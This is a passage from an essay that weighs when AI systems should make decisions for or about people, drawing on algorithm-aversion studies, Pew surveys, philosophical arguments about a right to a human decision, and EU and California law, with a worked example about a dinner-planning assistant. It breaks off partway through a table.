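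The bonus may not exist for every choice. In *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020) gave participants a simulated sales task or a card task, with or without a choice. People who had a choice were more satisfied with their gains, but choosing made no difference to how they felt about losses. In the London experiment, people paid just as much to choose when they could only avoid a loss. Together, the results suggest that people sometimes pay for a choice that won't make them happier with what they get, but the tasks differed enough that this is only a guess.

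Choosing probably adds most for the woman when several good dishes are on offer. If a strict diet leaves her with boiled fish or boiled chicken, picking the fish may not make it taste better, and she might prefer to have someone else to blame. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think delegation might have a value of its own when choosing is unpleasant or people don't want to be responsible for the result.

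### Objections to machines in particular

Psychologists test whether people object to machines as such by describing the same decision to participants with either a human or a machine making it. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies on driving, legal, medical and military decisions. Participants disliked machines making these decisions, even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they thought machines can neither fully think nor feel.

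Participants may still have been worried about accuracy, despite the result about good outcomes. A poor decision-maker can get a good outcome once, as when a drunk driver gets home safely. A participant who thinks that a machine can't understand what it is doing may reasonably expect its next decision to go badly.

In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) propose that people resist algorithms because they expect them to maximise some measured outcome, and they object to anyone deciding that way when the decision involves a moral trade-off. Chicago Booth, where both researchers work, describes a study in which 700 people read about a health insurer that wanted an algorithm to make certain decisions. The more morally relevant people found these decisions, the more inclined they were to switch to another insurer. In another study, participants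 also disliked humans who maximised when choosing which drugs to cover, but they still trusted humans more than algorithms.

Part of people's objection is to how they expect machines to decide, and a machine could decide differently. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by Myers and Everett (2025), with 2,604 people. Participants expected artificial moral advisers to be more utilitarian (judging actions by their overall results), and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. A good language model today can give weight to promises and fairness and explain why, so people who expect it only to maximise overall results are partly objecting to an older kind of machine.

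For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues held workshops in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants discussed AI systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police. They thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but mostly incapable of subjective or morally complex judgement. They valued being able to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system, which the researchers call negotiability.

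Current systems can hold that conversation. But a bank can forbid its system to make exceptions, as it can forbid its clerks, and then a better model won't help the customer. The woman has more luck with her planner, because she can tell it that she has had an awful day and wants chips.

Choosing a restaurant usually involves little moral trade-off, and Chicago Booth puts it in a grey area between finding a route and deciding which patients to treat first. We need evidence on a wider range of tasks to see how people feel about machines making ordinary decisions.

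### When people prefer the machine

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to a human when they think AI is more capable at the task and don't think the task requires treating them as individuals. If either condition fails, people prefer the human.

The results fit this pattern, with people favouring AI by 0.27 standard deviations where both conditions held and favouring humans by 0.50 elsewhere. If the answers in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, a gap of 0.50 means that a randomly picked answer about a human is more favourable than one about AI roughly 64% of the time. So even where people prefer humans, many are fairly comfortable with AI. According to MIT Sloan, people tended to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and estimating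 the period of a painting.

Coders classified the tasks by rating how capable AI seemed at each one and how much personalisation the task needed. The ratings can show which tasks go with a preference for humans, but not what each participant was thinking. "Personalisation" could also mean two things. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system for detecting skin cancer, because they feel that medical decisions require someone to understand their unique circumstances. They may doubt the system's competence, fearing that it will miss something about them. Or they may want somebody to recognise them as individuals, which a correct diagnosis wouldn't do. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, describes this wish for recognition as a psychological need.

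Personalised advice is different from a person's attention. A dinner-planning program with years of records about a woman can give her highly personalised advice, because it has more information about her circumstances than most of her friends do. If she still prefers a friend's suggestion that isn't as good, she probably values his attention.

The dislike of machines seems to be fading. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 results from two decades of consumer research covering 76,142 people. On average, people reacted 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to AI, but the difference was close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, which is a reason to be careful with experiments that ask people to imagine a machine they have never used.

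The change was clearest in judgements of how well AI performs. We would expect this if much of the old aversion was doubt about competence, since people have seen the systems improve. We would not expect better performance alone to reduce a dislike of losing control.

The two reviews reached conflicting findings about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people's preference for AI was stronger when it had a physical form, such as a restaurant robot, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people reacted most negatively to this kind of AI. The reviews drew on different studies and measured different reactions, so neither result alone is a sound basis for planning a product.

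People may be slowest to lose their doubts about machines' judgment in matters of taste. Bos and Lehmann, in *Let the Machine Decide*, note that people assume algorithms will be worse at tasks that seem subjective, and that this belief is becoming less accurate. The belief is sometimes justified, though, as the film ratings described earlier show.

Other research keeps the decision the same and varies only who makes it. In eleven studies, *Thumbs Up or Down* compared how consumers reacted when a human or an algorithm accepted or rejected their application. People were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a human, because they found it easier to see a human's decision as reflecting something about themselves. Who decided mattered less when they were rejected. The managers the researchers asked hadn't predicted this. If an algorithm approves a loan that a human would also have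 approved, the applicant loses only the feeling that somebody thought well of her. That loss is close to what Scanlon calls symbolic value.

People who seem to object to machines are sometimes objecting to a loss of control. *Don't patronize me!*, an experiment on people's wish to produce their own results, cites a finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they could, unless they could have a small effect on the prediction. If they had objected to the machine itself, a small adjustment shouldn't have satisfied them. A planner that lets the woman swap one dish a week might therefore win over people who would otherwise have refused it, though the swap could make her feel in control when she has very little control.

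### Where Americans want AI kept out

Experiments test the tasks researchers choose, usually on people who have just read a short description. Surveys cover more areas of life, but less carefully. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 what role AI should play in various areas, and published the shares who wanted it to play no role at all. The last column of the table is a judgement about the task, because the survey didn't ask people for their reasons in each area.

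| Area | What people answered | Would proof of accuracy settle the worry? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% want AI to play at least a small role | Mostly, because tomorrow shows whether the forecast was right |
| Developing new medicines | 66% want at least a small role | Mostly, because trials can test the medicine |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% want at least a small role | Partly, because people may also care about surveillance |
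| Mental health support | 46% want at least a small role | Partly, because some people want a human to listen |
| Selecting jurors | 47% want no role, 33% at least a small one | Partly, because it also matters who controls the selection |
| Governing the country | 60% want no role, 27% want one | No, because knowing best doesn't give a right to rule |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 66% want no role | Unclear |
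| Advising people about their faith in God | 73% want no role | No, because people don't agree on what a right answer would be |

People with more education were more willing to give AI a role in some tasks. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 85% wanted AI to have a role in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with no education beyond high school. For forecasting the weather, the figures were 88% and 62%. These gaps may reflect how much people know about what AI can do, in which case better information could close them. But majorities at every level of education wanted AI kept out of matchmaking.

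Accuracy may still matter in love. People with and without degrees may all believe that nobody can predict it, in which case a dating service with an excellent record might change their minds. But a believer might want religious guidance only from someone who shares the faith, even if a system could quote scripture perfectly and answer every question about doctrine.

Fear of losing control also does not easily explain the answers about faith. The survey asked about advice, which a believer is free to ignore. Someone who says no must either doubt the advice or think a machine is the wrong source for it. All three reasons could apply at once to governing the country, where elections already give some people the right to decide.

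Many people accept some help from AI in their own lives but want more control over it. Kennedy and colleagues found that 73% would let AI help at least a little with everyday tasks, but only 13% would let it help a lot, and 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. These answers are compatible, since a person might like an AI planner's help with dinner and still want it to stop reading her medical results.

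The survey also found a worry that fits none of the three reasons. About half of respondents were extremely or very concerned that AI will make people worse at doing things on their own. Forty percent thought it would make people worse at making difficult decisions, while 19% thought it would make them better. Someone could trust the planner completely, care little about control, have nothing against machines, and still refuse because she doesn't want to forget how to cook. This worry is close to Mill's point about practice.

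Opinion hasn't softened much since then, even though people use AI more. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, the Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier and 37% in 2021. The survey measures something different from the experiments in which aversion is disappearing, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Someone can like what a planner does for her and still worry about what AI will do to the country.

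### What a refusal is evidence of

People who refuse to let a machine decide may be expressing what they value or making a mistake. We can partly find out which by correcting possible mistakes and asking again. Someone who refuses a planner because she thinks it can't handle her allergy may accept it once she has seen its record. If she has seen the record, tried the planner for a month and still wants to choose for herself, it is hard to argue that she has misunderstood something. The participants who paid to pick their own shapes are a weaker example, because they still slightly overrated themselves after seeing the advisers' success rates.

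Habit is harder to separate from value. The woman may have planned her dinners with a pencil every Sunday for 30 years and may expect to miss it. If she stops and doesn't miss it, perhaps the planning was only familiar and she never valued it. But she may also have valued it and lost her taste for it after stopping. Being content after a month would fit either explanation. She would learn more by going back to the pencil for a few Sundays and seeing whether she enjoys it.

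A preference for control may not be a mistake, even when it costs money. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call their participants' choices suboptimal, but only for earning money. A person who pays £2.50 because she enjoys choosing has bought something, just as if she had spent it on a coffee. She would be making a mistake if she paid because of a general belief that her own choices suit her best, in a case where they plainly didn't. We can't tell from the experiments which of these reasons the participants had.

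The woman doesn't have to pass any of these tests when the decision is about her own dinners. If she says no because she read a silly article about robots, her reason is bad but her refusal still counts. The quality of people's reasons matters more when someone has to make a rule for everyone. Surveys and experiments are useful for that, provided the rule-maker first discounts any doubts that are no longer justified for current systems.

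Popular resistance also has limits as an argument for restricting people who don't share it. Two-thirds of Americans want AI kept out of judging whether two people could fall in love. That is a good reason not to require every dating service to use AI for this, but it doesn't justify stopping a lonely man from asking a program whether he and his neighbour might get on. Mill's principle protects him from the majority's distaste as much as it protects the woman from the planner.

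Acceptance is even weaker evidence than refusal. People accept things because they are tired, the setting was already on, or nobody mentioned an alternative. If the planner starts unprompted and 95% of customers never turn it off, the company has learned that few people minded enough to find the button, but not how many would have said yes if asked. A steady fall in complaints wouldn't show that the company had been right to start without asking either, because customers get used to things, and reactance fades once people stop thinking of the choice as theirs.

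Even sincere, well-informed consent covers only the decisions a person is entitled to hand over. In the 2025 survey, 70% of Americans wanted AI to play at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits. Someone who has never claimed a benefit risks nothing by giving that answer, because the machine will be deciding whether to suspect other people.

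## When the machine decides about someone else

Suppose the woman's doctor recommends an operation on her back. Her health insurer uses an AI system to decide which treatments are medically necessary, and the system turns her down. She can't object that the decision was hers to make, as she did with the dinners. She decides whether to have the operation, but not whether the insurer pays for it out of other people's premiums. Likewise, a defendant has no right to choose his own sentence, and an applicant can't give himself the job.

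She can still claim that the insurer should look at the facts of her case, apply the same rules to her as to everyone else, give her its reasons and let her challenge them. People disagree about whether she can also insist that a human make the decision.

Her permission can't settle whether the machine should decide, as it did in the kitchen, because the insurer handed over the decision and she lives with the result. Some cases fall in between, such as when she lets the planner choose a menu for six friends. Although they didn't choose the planner, they can tell her what they don't eat, or stay home. But a patient can rarely change insurers during an illness, and a defendant can't decline his trial.

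### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues that a grave decision made by a machine can wrong someone even when the decision is correct. She focuses on people who already have duties to the person they decide about, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient.

1. The judge owes the defendant recognition respect.
2. To show it, she has to do more than reach the right result. She has to understand what the sentence will do to this man's life, adopt it as her own judgement and face him with it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
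3. An AI system can't do this, because it isn't conscious of itself and doesn't share human vulnerability.
4. So a defendant whom a machine sentences goes without something the court owed him, even if a good judge would have given him the same sentence.

The second step is the most convincing. If a judge sent a man to prison for life and felt nothing, we would think something was wrong with her, even if the sentence was correct. Susienka adds that judges who impose punishments in person have to keep asking whether the law should require those punishments. A court that only passed on a machine's output would face that question less often.

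The third step is more open to dispute, since nobody has settled what machines may come to experience. Susienka's fallback is that even an AI able to bear the weight wouldn't have the obligations that people in a society have to one another. That argument is more persuasive about a judge than about an insurer's reviewer, who has never met the patient. She also objects that machines judge people by statistics about others like them. This is a weak objection to a system that has read the woman's whole medical record, especially as doctors also rely on what happened to earlier patients.

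A bigger difficulty is that human deciders often don't bear the weight of their decisions either. A magistrate with forty cases to finish before lunch may barely look up. Susienka's argument therefore supports a right to a kind of attention that many people don't get now, and that a human decider doesn't guarantee. The argument also leaves room for a machine to help, because a judge who studies the case, comes to agree with the machine's recommendation and explains it to the defendant has made the judgement her own.

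### Who answers for the decision

The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) opens with a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation. According to the slide, a computer can never be held accountable, so it must never make a management decision. The premise is close to Moor's view that computers cause outcomes without being responsible for them. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the people who use the computer can answer for what it does, as the insurer would have to if the woman sued it over its system.

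Besides compensation, she needs the decision to be answerable, which means she can ask someone why it went against her, and that person can defend or change it and will face consequences if it was indefensible. The executive who bought the system can explain why the insurer uses it, but has never seen her scans. The engineers know how they trained it, but not whether her back needs an operation. Each of them can answer for part of what happened, but possibly none of them can answer for the refusal.

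The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* goes further, arguing that if a computer made an original decision, no one could be held responsible, because responsibility requires a grasp of moral reasons that computers can never have. This overlooks the insurer, which chose to let the system decide. The insurer could also keep the system and make someone answerable for its refusals by naming a doctor who will reopen them. That doctor would need time, the patient's records and the power to overrule the machine. Without these she would become what the legal scholar Karen Yeung, whom Susienka quotes, calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system she only partly controls.

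Answerability is easier to provide than what Susienka asks for. If the refusal was correct, a doctor who can explain it to the woman may have answered her fully. Susienka would still want someone to have faced what the refusal meant for her before the insurer sent it.

### Tasioulas and Huq on a right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she wants public debate to determine which. She cites the philosopher John Tasioulas and the legal scholar Aziz Huq as advocates of such a right. She is correct about Tasioulas, but Huq argues against it.

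Tasioulas's *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) criticises the approach to AI ethics that aims to satisfy as many human preferences as possible. If ethics involves more than satisfying preferences, an institution might treat someone badly even while giving them the best available outcome. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Aristotle and AI* (2024), which Tasioulas wrote with the classicist Josiah Ober, proposes a "qualified" human right that could take several forms. A ban might keep AI systems out of sentencing. An opt-out would let someone ask for a human reviewer before an insurer decided. An appeal would let the machine decide first and have a human reconsider if the person objected. Appeals cost the institution least, but they are the easiest to turn into a formality.

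Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines government decisions that give people benefits or restrict their freedom, and finds no argument strong enough to support a general right to have a human make them. One of his examples shows that preferring human judgment can lead to worse results. In 2018, after pressure from the community, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who made the decisions instead found defective pipes far less often.

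The same reasoning applies to the woman's insurer. Suppose its system wrongly refuses one patient in a hundred, and human reviewers wrongly refuse five. If everyone gets a human decision, four more people in every hundred go without treatment they need. A patient who doesn't know whether she will be one of them has a good reason to prefer the machine, and perhaps a right to it. A defendant could make the same argument if a judge is more likely than the machine to jail him by mistake.

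### Adding a human to catch mistakes

A natural response is to keep the machine and let a human correct it. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person checked the result and found the mistake.

Human reviewers can reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones, though the story shows only the benefit of review. In an invented example, the insurer's system refuses 200 claims, 30 of them wrongly, and every patient appeals to a human who correctly judges 80% of the wrong refusals and 80% of the right ones.

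| | Before the appeals | After the appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Claims wrongly refused | 30 | 6 |
| Claims wrongly paid | 0 | 34 |
| Total mistakes | 30 | 40 |

The reviewer helps 24 patients but makes the system less accurate. Huq cites real cases of this kind. In one study, probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool lowered its overall accuracy. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, almost doubling in some places.

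However, Huq's concern with total errors leaves out how bad each error is. If a wrong refusal is *w* times as bad as a wrong payment, the appeals do more good than harm when 30*w* is greater than 6*w* + 34, or when *w* is more than about 1.4. Leaving a patient in pain is often much worse than paying for a treatment she didn't need, so the insurer should probably offer appeals even though they lower its accuracy. In bail decisions, appeals may do more harm than good, because a defendant whom a reviewer wrongly releases may commit a violent crime.

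Huq also points out that the people who appeal tend to have more money or education, and don't always have good cases. An insurer could reduce this problem by having doctors review every refusal, whether or not the patient appeals.

### Whether a human decision shows more respect

Huq doubts that a human decision gives people more dignity than a machine's. Someone who applies for welfare may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry or dislikes her, and she may find a machine less humiliating. He suspects that the demand for a human reviewer may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary.

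That seems right about a parking fine. It is less convincing about a life sentence, where a man could reasonably want someone to have understood what was happening to him, even if people in his society had become accustomed not to expect it. But Susienka accepts that some people might prefer an AI judge, for example because human judges have a record of bias against people like them, and she would let them have one. If the right exists to protect the defendant's dignity, he should be able to waive it. Courts would then have to stop defendants from choosing whichever judge they expected to be more lenient, since victims are also owed a fair decision.

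In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the argument that human judgement is so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Flaws in human judgement don't show that a machine judges well. But once tests show that a machine handles those considerations well, anyone who still objects needs an argument like Susienka's, which doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes.

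Huq makes a large exception for decisions with an ethical element, which include much of what courts do. He presented this as a limit of machine learning, and the systems he had in mind predicted outcomes from past data. Today's systems can discuss competing moral considerations and apply them to a case, so his exception now needs a different defence, perhaps that a community should settle its own values.

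He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. The decision would come from a system that has sound training data, meets industry standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his idea more simply as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. This is a better general rule than requiring a human to make every decision, but it doesn't answer Susienka's narrower claim about the gravest decisions, because she grants that the machine's decision may be the better one.

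### When a person only signs

Institutions often try to combine machine and human judgment by having a person approve what the machine recommends. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use AI for rulings on unemployment benefits. The system would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence, and recommend approving, denying or changing the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign the ruling. The aim was to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes.

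A referee can't study a hearing in five minutes. If she agrees with the system, she only has to sign, but if she disagrees, she has to revise the document and the agency investigates the discrepancy, so she has a reason to agree even when she has doubts. The claimant gets a ruling signed by a person who has used hardly any judgement and hasn't given the case the attention Susienka has in mind.

It would be better to admit that the machine decides and offer a proper appeal. If one claimant in ten appealed and a referee spent the full three hours on each appeal, referee time would average only 18 minutes across all claims.

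### D'Amato's computer judge

The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, proposed a thought experiment that helps show what a human judge adds. He imagined that existing rules and precedents settled even the hardest legal questions, and that a computer could always find the answer. A jury would still establish the facts. From those facts, the computer would produce a number, such as 0.476 or −0.77. A positive number would mean the plaintiff won, a negative number would mean the defendant won, and a number near zero would mean the case was close.

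The computer always gets the existing law right, so anything we would miss about the judge must be something other than legal accuracy. D'Amato asked whether some of what we would miss was worth keeping, since "human judgment" might be a polite name for bias, such as a judge's unconscious preference for people who are deferential in court.

D'Amato also saw drawbacks. The law would stop developing, because new decisions would only repeat the old ones. People might feel that the courts had become inhuman. And a jury that thinks a law unjust can acquit someone who plainly broke it, which a computer bound to follow the law could never do. For such reasons, he thought criminal cases would be the worst place to start.

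He would have begun with procedural questions, such as which state's law applies to a car accident. The parties can spend huge amounts of money arguing about these, and he believed most people would rather have a cheap, quick answer than a right one. A higher court could re-examine any case that scored between −0.05 and 0.05.

D'Amato's starting point makes sense on Susienka's view too, since nobody needs a judge to bear the moral weight of deciding that Nebraska law applies. D'Amato also had a good reply to people who compare the machine with an ideal human. He criticised Weizenbaum for opposing computer psychotherapy when most people couldn't afford any other kind. Similarly, a man who would otherwise wait a year in jail for a judge to hear his case might sensibly choose a machine that could hear it this week.

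Frozen law is a bad result, so it counts against the computer's competence, and engineers might be able to fix the problem. A modern system could propose a new interpretation when the old one produced injustice. But it would then be helping to make the law, and a good interpretation wouldn't by itself give the system or its makers the authority to do that.

### What entitles an institution to decide this way

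In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) call this the question of legitimacy, meaning what makes it permissible for someone to hold power over others. They complain that researchers often show that a system is accurate, fair or efficient instead of answering this question. Those qualities show that someone uses power well, but not that they are entitled to it, just as Estlund's experts don't become bosses by being correct. Public acceptance doesn't show this either, because people tend to stop questioning systems they use every day.

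An institution that automates a decision often already has the authority to make it. The law lets employers choose whom to hire, and an employer that uses software to apply its own criteria may need no further justification. But automation can give power to someone new. American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and its maker, Northpointe, kept the details secret. As Lazar (2022) points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the company's chief executive could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use one definition of fairness instead of another. A defendant could object that nobody had elected the chief executive to do that, even if a conscientious human judge made the final decision.

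Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways to justify such power. The first is consent, which can work when little is at stake. The woman can't meaningfully consent to her insurer's system if she doesn't understand it, or if every insurer uses one. Consent works worst for poor people, who have the fewest alternatives.

Another possibility is public reason, which requires a justification that no reasonable person would reject. This may settle basic rights, but it leaves many details open. For example, reasonable people disagree about how many harmless defendants a court should keep in jail to prevent one violent crime.

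Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over how institutions use these systems. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee good outcomes, but it would at least let the public choose how to balance the two kinds of mistake, and change its mind later, instead of leaving that to a company's engineers.

Lazar argues that the public can't authorise power it can't see. In his example, a town secretly picks 100 people at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, you can't tell whether she is a constable or just a bossy stranger, and Lazar thinks she has no real authority over you. He concludes that institutions that use AI to govern people must be able to explain their systems well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to check that they are using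 their power properly.

On his view, institutions owe this explanation mainly to the public, and explaining the whole system may be enough. That helps voters and journalists more than it helps the woman, who needs a reason specific to her back in order to appeal. She may learn that her insurer's system is lawful and well tested and still not know why it refused her operation.

### What the law requires

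Laws protecting people from automated decisions are older than modern AI. According to Huq, a French law of 1978 barred courts from basing judgements of people's conduct on automatic profiles of their personality. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, is now the best-known rule. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

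The article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Huq notes that meaningful human review takes a decision outside it, but that the regulation doesn't explain how to assess the review's quality. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

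Article 22 gives no reason for the right. The regulation's preamble mentions reducing errors and preventing discrimination, but Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, finds motives ranging from accurate decisions to individual dignity, so the reasons concern both error and appropriateness. Adam-Prassl concludes that the right has achieved none of these aims, and wants legal mechanisms that do more for human agency than putting a person in the loop. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 that would make it easier to justify automated decisions under a contract.

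The EU AI Act doesn't generally require a human to decide. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations that use these systems must assign trained people with the authority to oversee them. Those people should be able to override the system and should know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the concern is mostly with errors and the harm they cause. The preamble makes a judgement about appropriateness in the case of courts, where it allows AI to support judges but states that the final decision must remain a human one. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late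 as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so an organisation needs to check which date applies to its system.

International law has moved more slowly on machines that could decide whom to kill. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on weapons, but the talks have not produced a binding treaty.

A California law fits the woman's case almost exactly. Since January 2025, Senate Bill 1120 has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. AI may still help approve claims quickly, which makes sense if wrong refusals are worse than wrong payments.

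The reasons written into the California law mainly concern error. Insurers' tools must consider the individual patient and not only group data, and insurers must review the tools to improve their accuracy. Yet the ban has no exception for a system that proves more accurate than the physicians. Lawmakers who care only about mistakes should be willing to add an exception when the evidence is good enough, but if they also believe that a person should take responsibility for refusing someone care, they have a reason to keep the ban however good the machines become.

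## Weighing better results against the person's claim to decide

If AI systems become better than physicians at judging which operations patients need, California will have to weigh better results against the wish to have a person take responsibility. The woman faces a smaller version of this problem at home. The planner picks better dinners than she does, but the choice is hers, and on some evenings she would be sorry to lose it. Moor examined three simple rules for deciding which consideration should take priority and rejected them all, though he found each plausible.

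### Three rules that Moor rejected

One rule would bar computers from making any decision that humans want to make. It explains why a computer should not decide which shoe a person puts on first. But Moor also imagined a computer that saved many lives because it was much better than people at diagnosing illness and suggesting treatment. He thought the lives saved would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if people wanted to decide themselves.

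If Moor means physicians who want to go on diagnosing because they enjoy it, their enjoyment counts for very little against their patients' lives. So he has a good counterexample to the rule, but it doesn't show that a computer may overrule a patient who refuses treatment.

Another rule would keep computers away from any decision that humans make more competently. Moor replied that some factory work and long space voyages are so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it would be better to use computers, even if they decided somewhat worse. Similarly, if the woman dreads thinking about dinner after a long shift, a planner that narrowly lost her trial might still be worth having.

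The last rule would forbid any computer decision that humans can't override. Moor imagined a case in which human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, computers drive much more safely, and accidents rise sharply whenever people override the computers. He argued that it would then be better to make overriding practically impossible.

His argument works for cars because a passenger who grabs the wheel has no time to think and endangers other people. When the woman sends back the lentils, she has time to think and endangers no one else. People can also give up the power to overrule each decision while keeping the power to end the arrangement. For example, a car with no steering wheel can still have a button that makes it pull over and stop.

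Moor's example also counts against a common proposal that humans should keep more control as the risks rise. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) would let AI decide routine matters such as data entry on its own, propose decisions under supervision where the risk is moderate, and only support a human decision-maker where the risk is high, as with surgical robots. But high stakes are also a reason to want the best available decision-maker, which may be a machine. They also make it more important that a person answers for the decision, though that person need not be the one who makes it.

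Moor concluded that we should regard computer decision making instrumentally, asking in each situation whether using a computer would better promote our values and goals. His three rules identify considerations that matter, such as the pleasure of deciding, but high enough stakes on the other side can outweigh any of them.

### When two experts disagree

Millar and Kerr, in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, make a more detailed case for giving the decision to whoever, or whatever, decides better. They wrote after IBM's Watson, a question-answering computer, had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and begun helping doctors choose cancer drugs. They call a robot an expert if strong evidence shows that it consistently does better than the average human expert at a well-defined set of tasks.

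Millar and Kerr start from evidence-based medicine, the principle that doctors should act on the best evidence. A pharmacist should recommend acetaminophen for a high fever if the alternatives work less well. For the same reason, they argue, a hospital should follow an expert robot when it disagrees with a human expert and there is no time to compare their reasons. Sometimes a doctor will overrule the robot and turn out to be right. Millar and Kerr call this moral luck, because the robot's record was the only good guide to which of them to trust when she had to decide.

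They mention a robot that gets nine cases out of ten right and a human who gets seven. Suppose each case has only two possible answers and the robot's mistakes are unrelated to the human's.

- The robot is right and the human wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases.
- The human is right and the robot wrong in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of cases.

The doctor and the robot disagree in 34% of cases, and the robot is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. A doctor who always insisted on her own answer would therefore be wrong in about 79% of them.

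But a doctor could choose to overrule the robot only when she knows something it doesn't, such as when the patient has just admitted to taking a drug that isn't in his records. Millar and Kerr object that experts who disagree usually both think the evidence is clearly on their side. That is true, but a hospital can record which kinds of override turn out well. If doctors are right 80% of the time when they overrule the robot because of something a patient has just told them, evidence-based practice supports letting them do it.

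This argument also covers less than it may seem to. It compares two advisers, the doctor and the robot, and neither is the patient. Evidence can show which treatment is more likely to produce a desirable result once someone has decided what is desirable. Nobody disputes that a lower fever is better, but whether four more months of life are worth a harsh treatment is a question for the patient. Even a robot that always predicted the four months correctly would have no special standing to answer it. Millar and Kerr acknowledge that they have given little thought to why it might be good for humans to keep some control.

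### When a law may restrict a choice

Scanlon put the person's side of the balance into his account of paternalism. He thought that a law restricting people's choices for their own good is likely to seem justified under four conditions:

1. People who make a certain choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss.
2. In the circumstances, letting people choose is a poor way to protect them from that loss.
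3. They would lose very little demonstrative value if they didn't have the choice.
4. The tendency to choose badly is widely shared, so the law doesn't treat any particular group as inferior.

A ban on selling a sauce contaminated with peanuts easily meets all four conditions. The loss can be fatal, shoppers can't see the peanuts, nobody expresses anything by buying a contaminated sauce, and anyone might make the same mistake. A law that made the woman eat the planner's dinners would fail the first, because a slightly dull Tuesday dinner isn't a serious loss. Improving the planner wouldn't change this, since missing a superb dinner isn't a serious loss either.

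Salt is a harder case. Heart disease is serious and many people eat too much salt, but the woman gets a lot of demonstrative value from her grandmother's stew. Scanlon thought people resent paternalism most in cases like this, where they dispute how serious the loss is or how foolish the choice is. The woman may know exactly what the stew does to her blood pressure and think it's worth it. If so, a law against it would treat her as incompetent when she only differs from the majority in what she values.

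These are conditions for laws, which apply to everyone and which voters can change. If a planner correctly works out that a choice meets all four, it has a good reason to warn the woman, but it doesn't have a legislature's authority.

### Putting numbers on a week of dinners

Where no law is needed, the woman can do the weighing herself. In an invented example, the dinners she picks score 7.0 on average and the planner's score 7.6. Choosing is worth another 0.2 to her on each of five weekdays. It is worth another 1.0 on the two evenings a week when she eats with friends, because choosing the meal shows that she has thought about them.

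| Who chooses | Five weekday dinners | Two social evenings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chooses every dinner | 5 × (7.0 + 0.2) = 36 | 2 × (7.0 + 1.0) = 16 | 52 |
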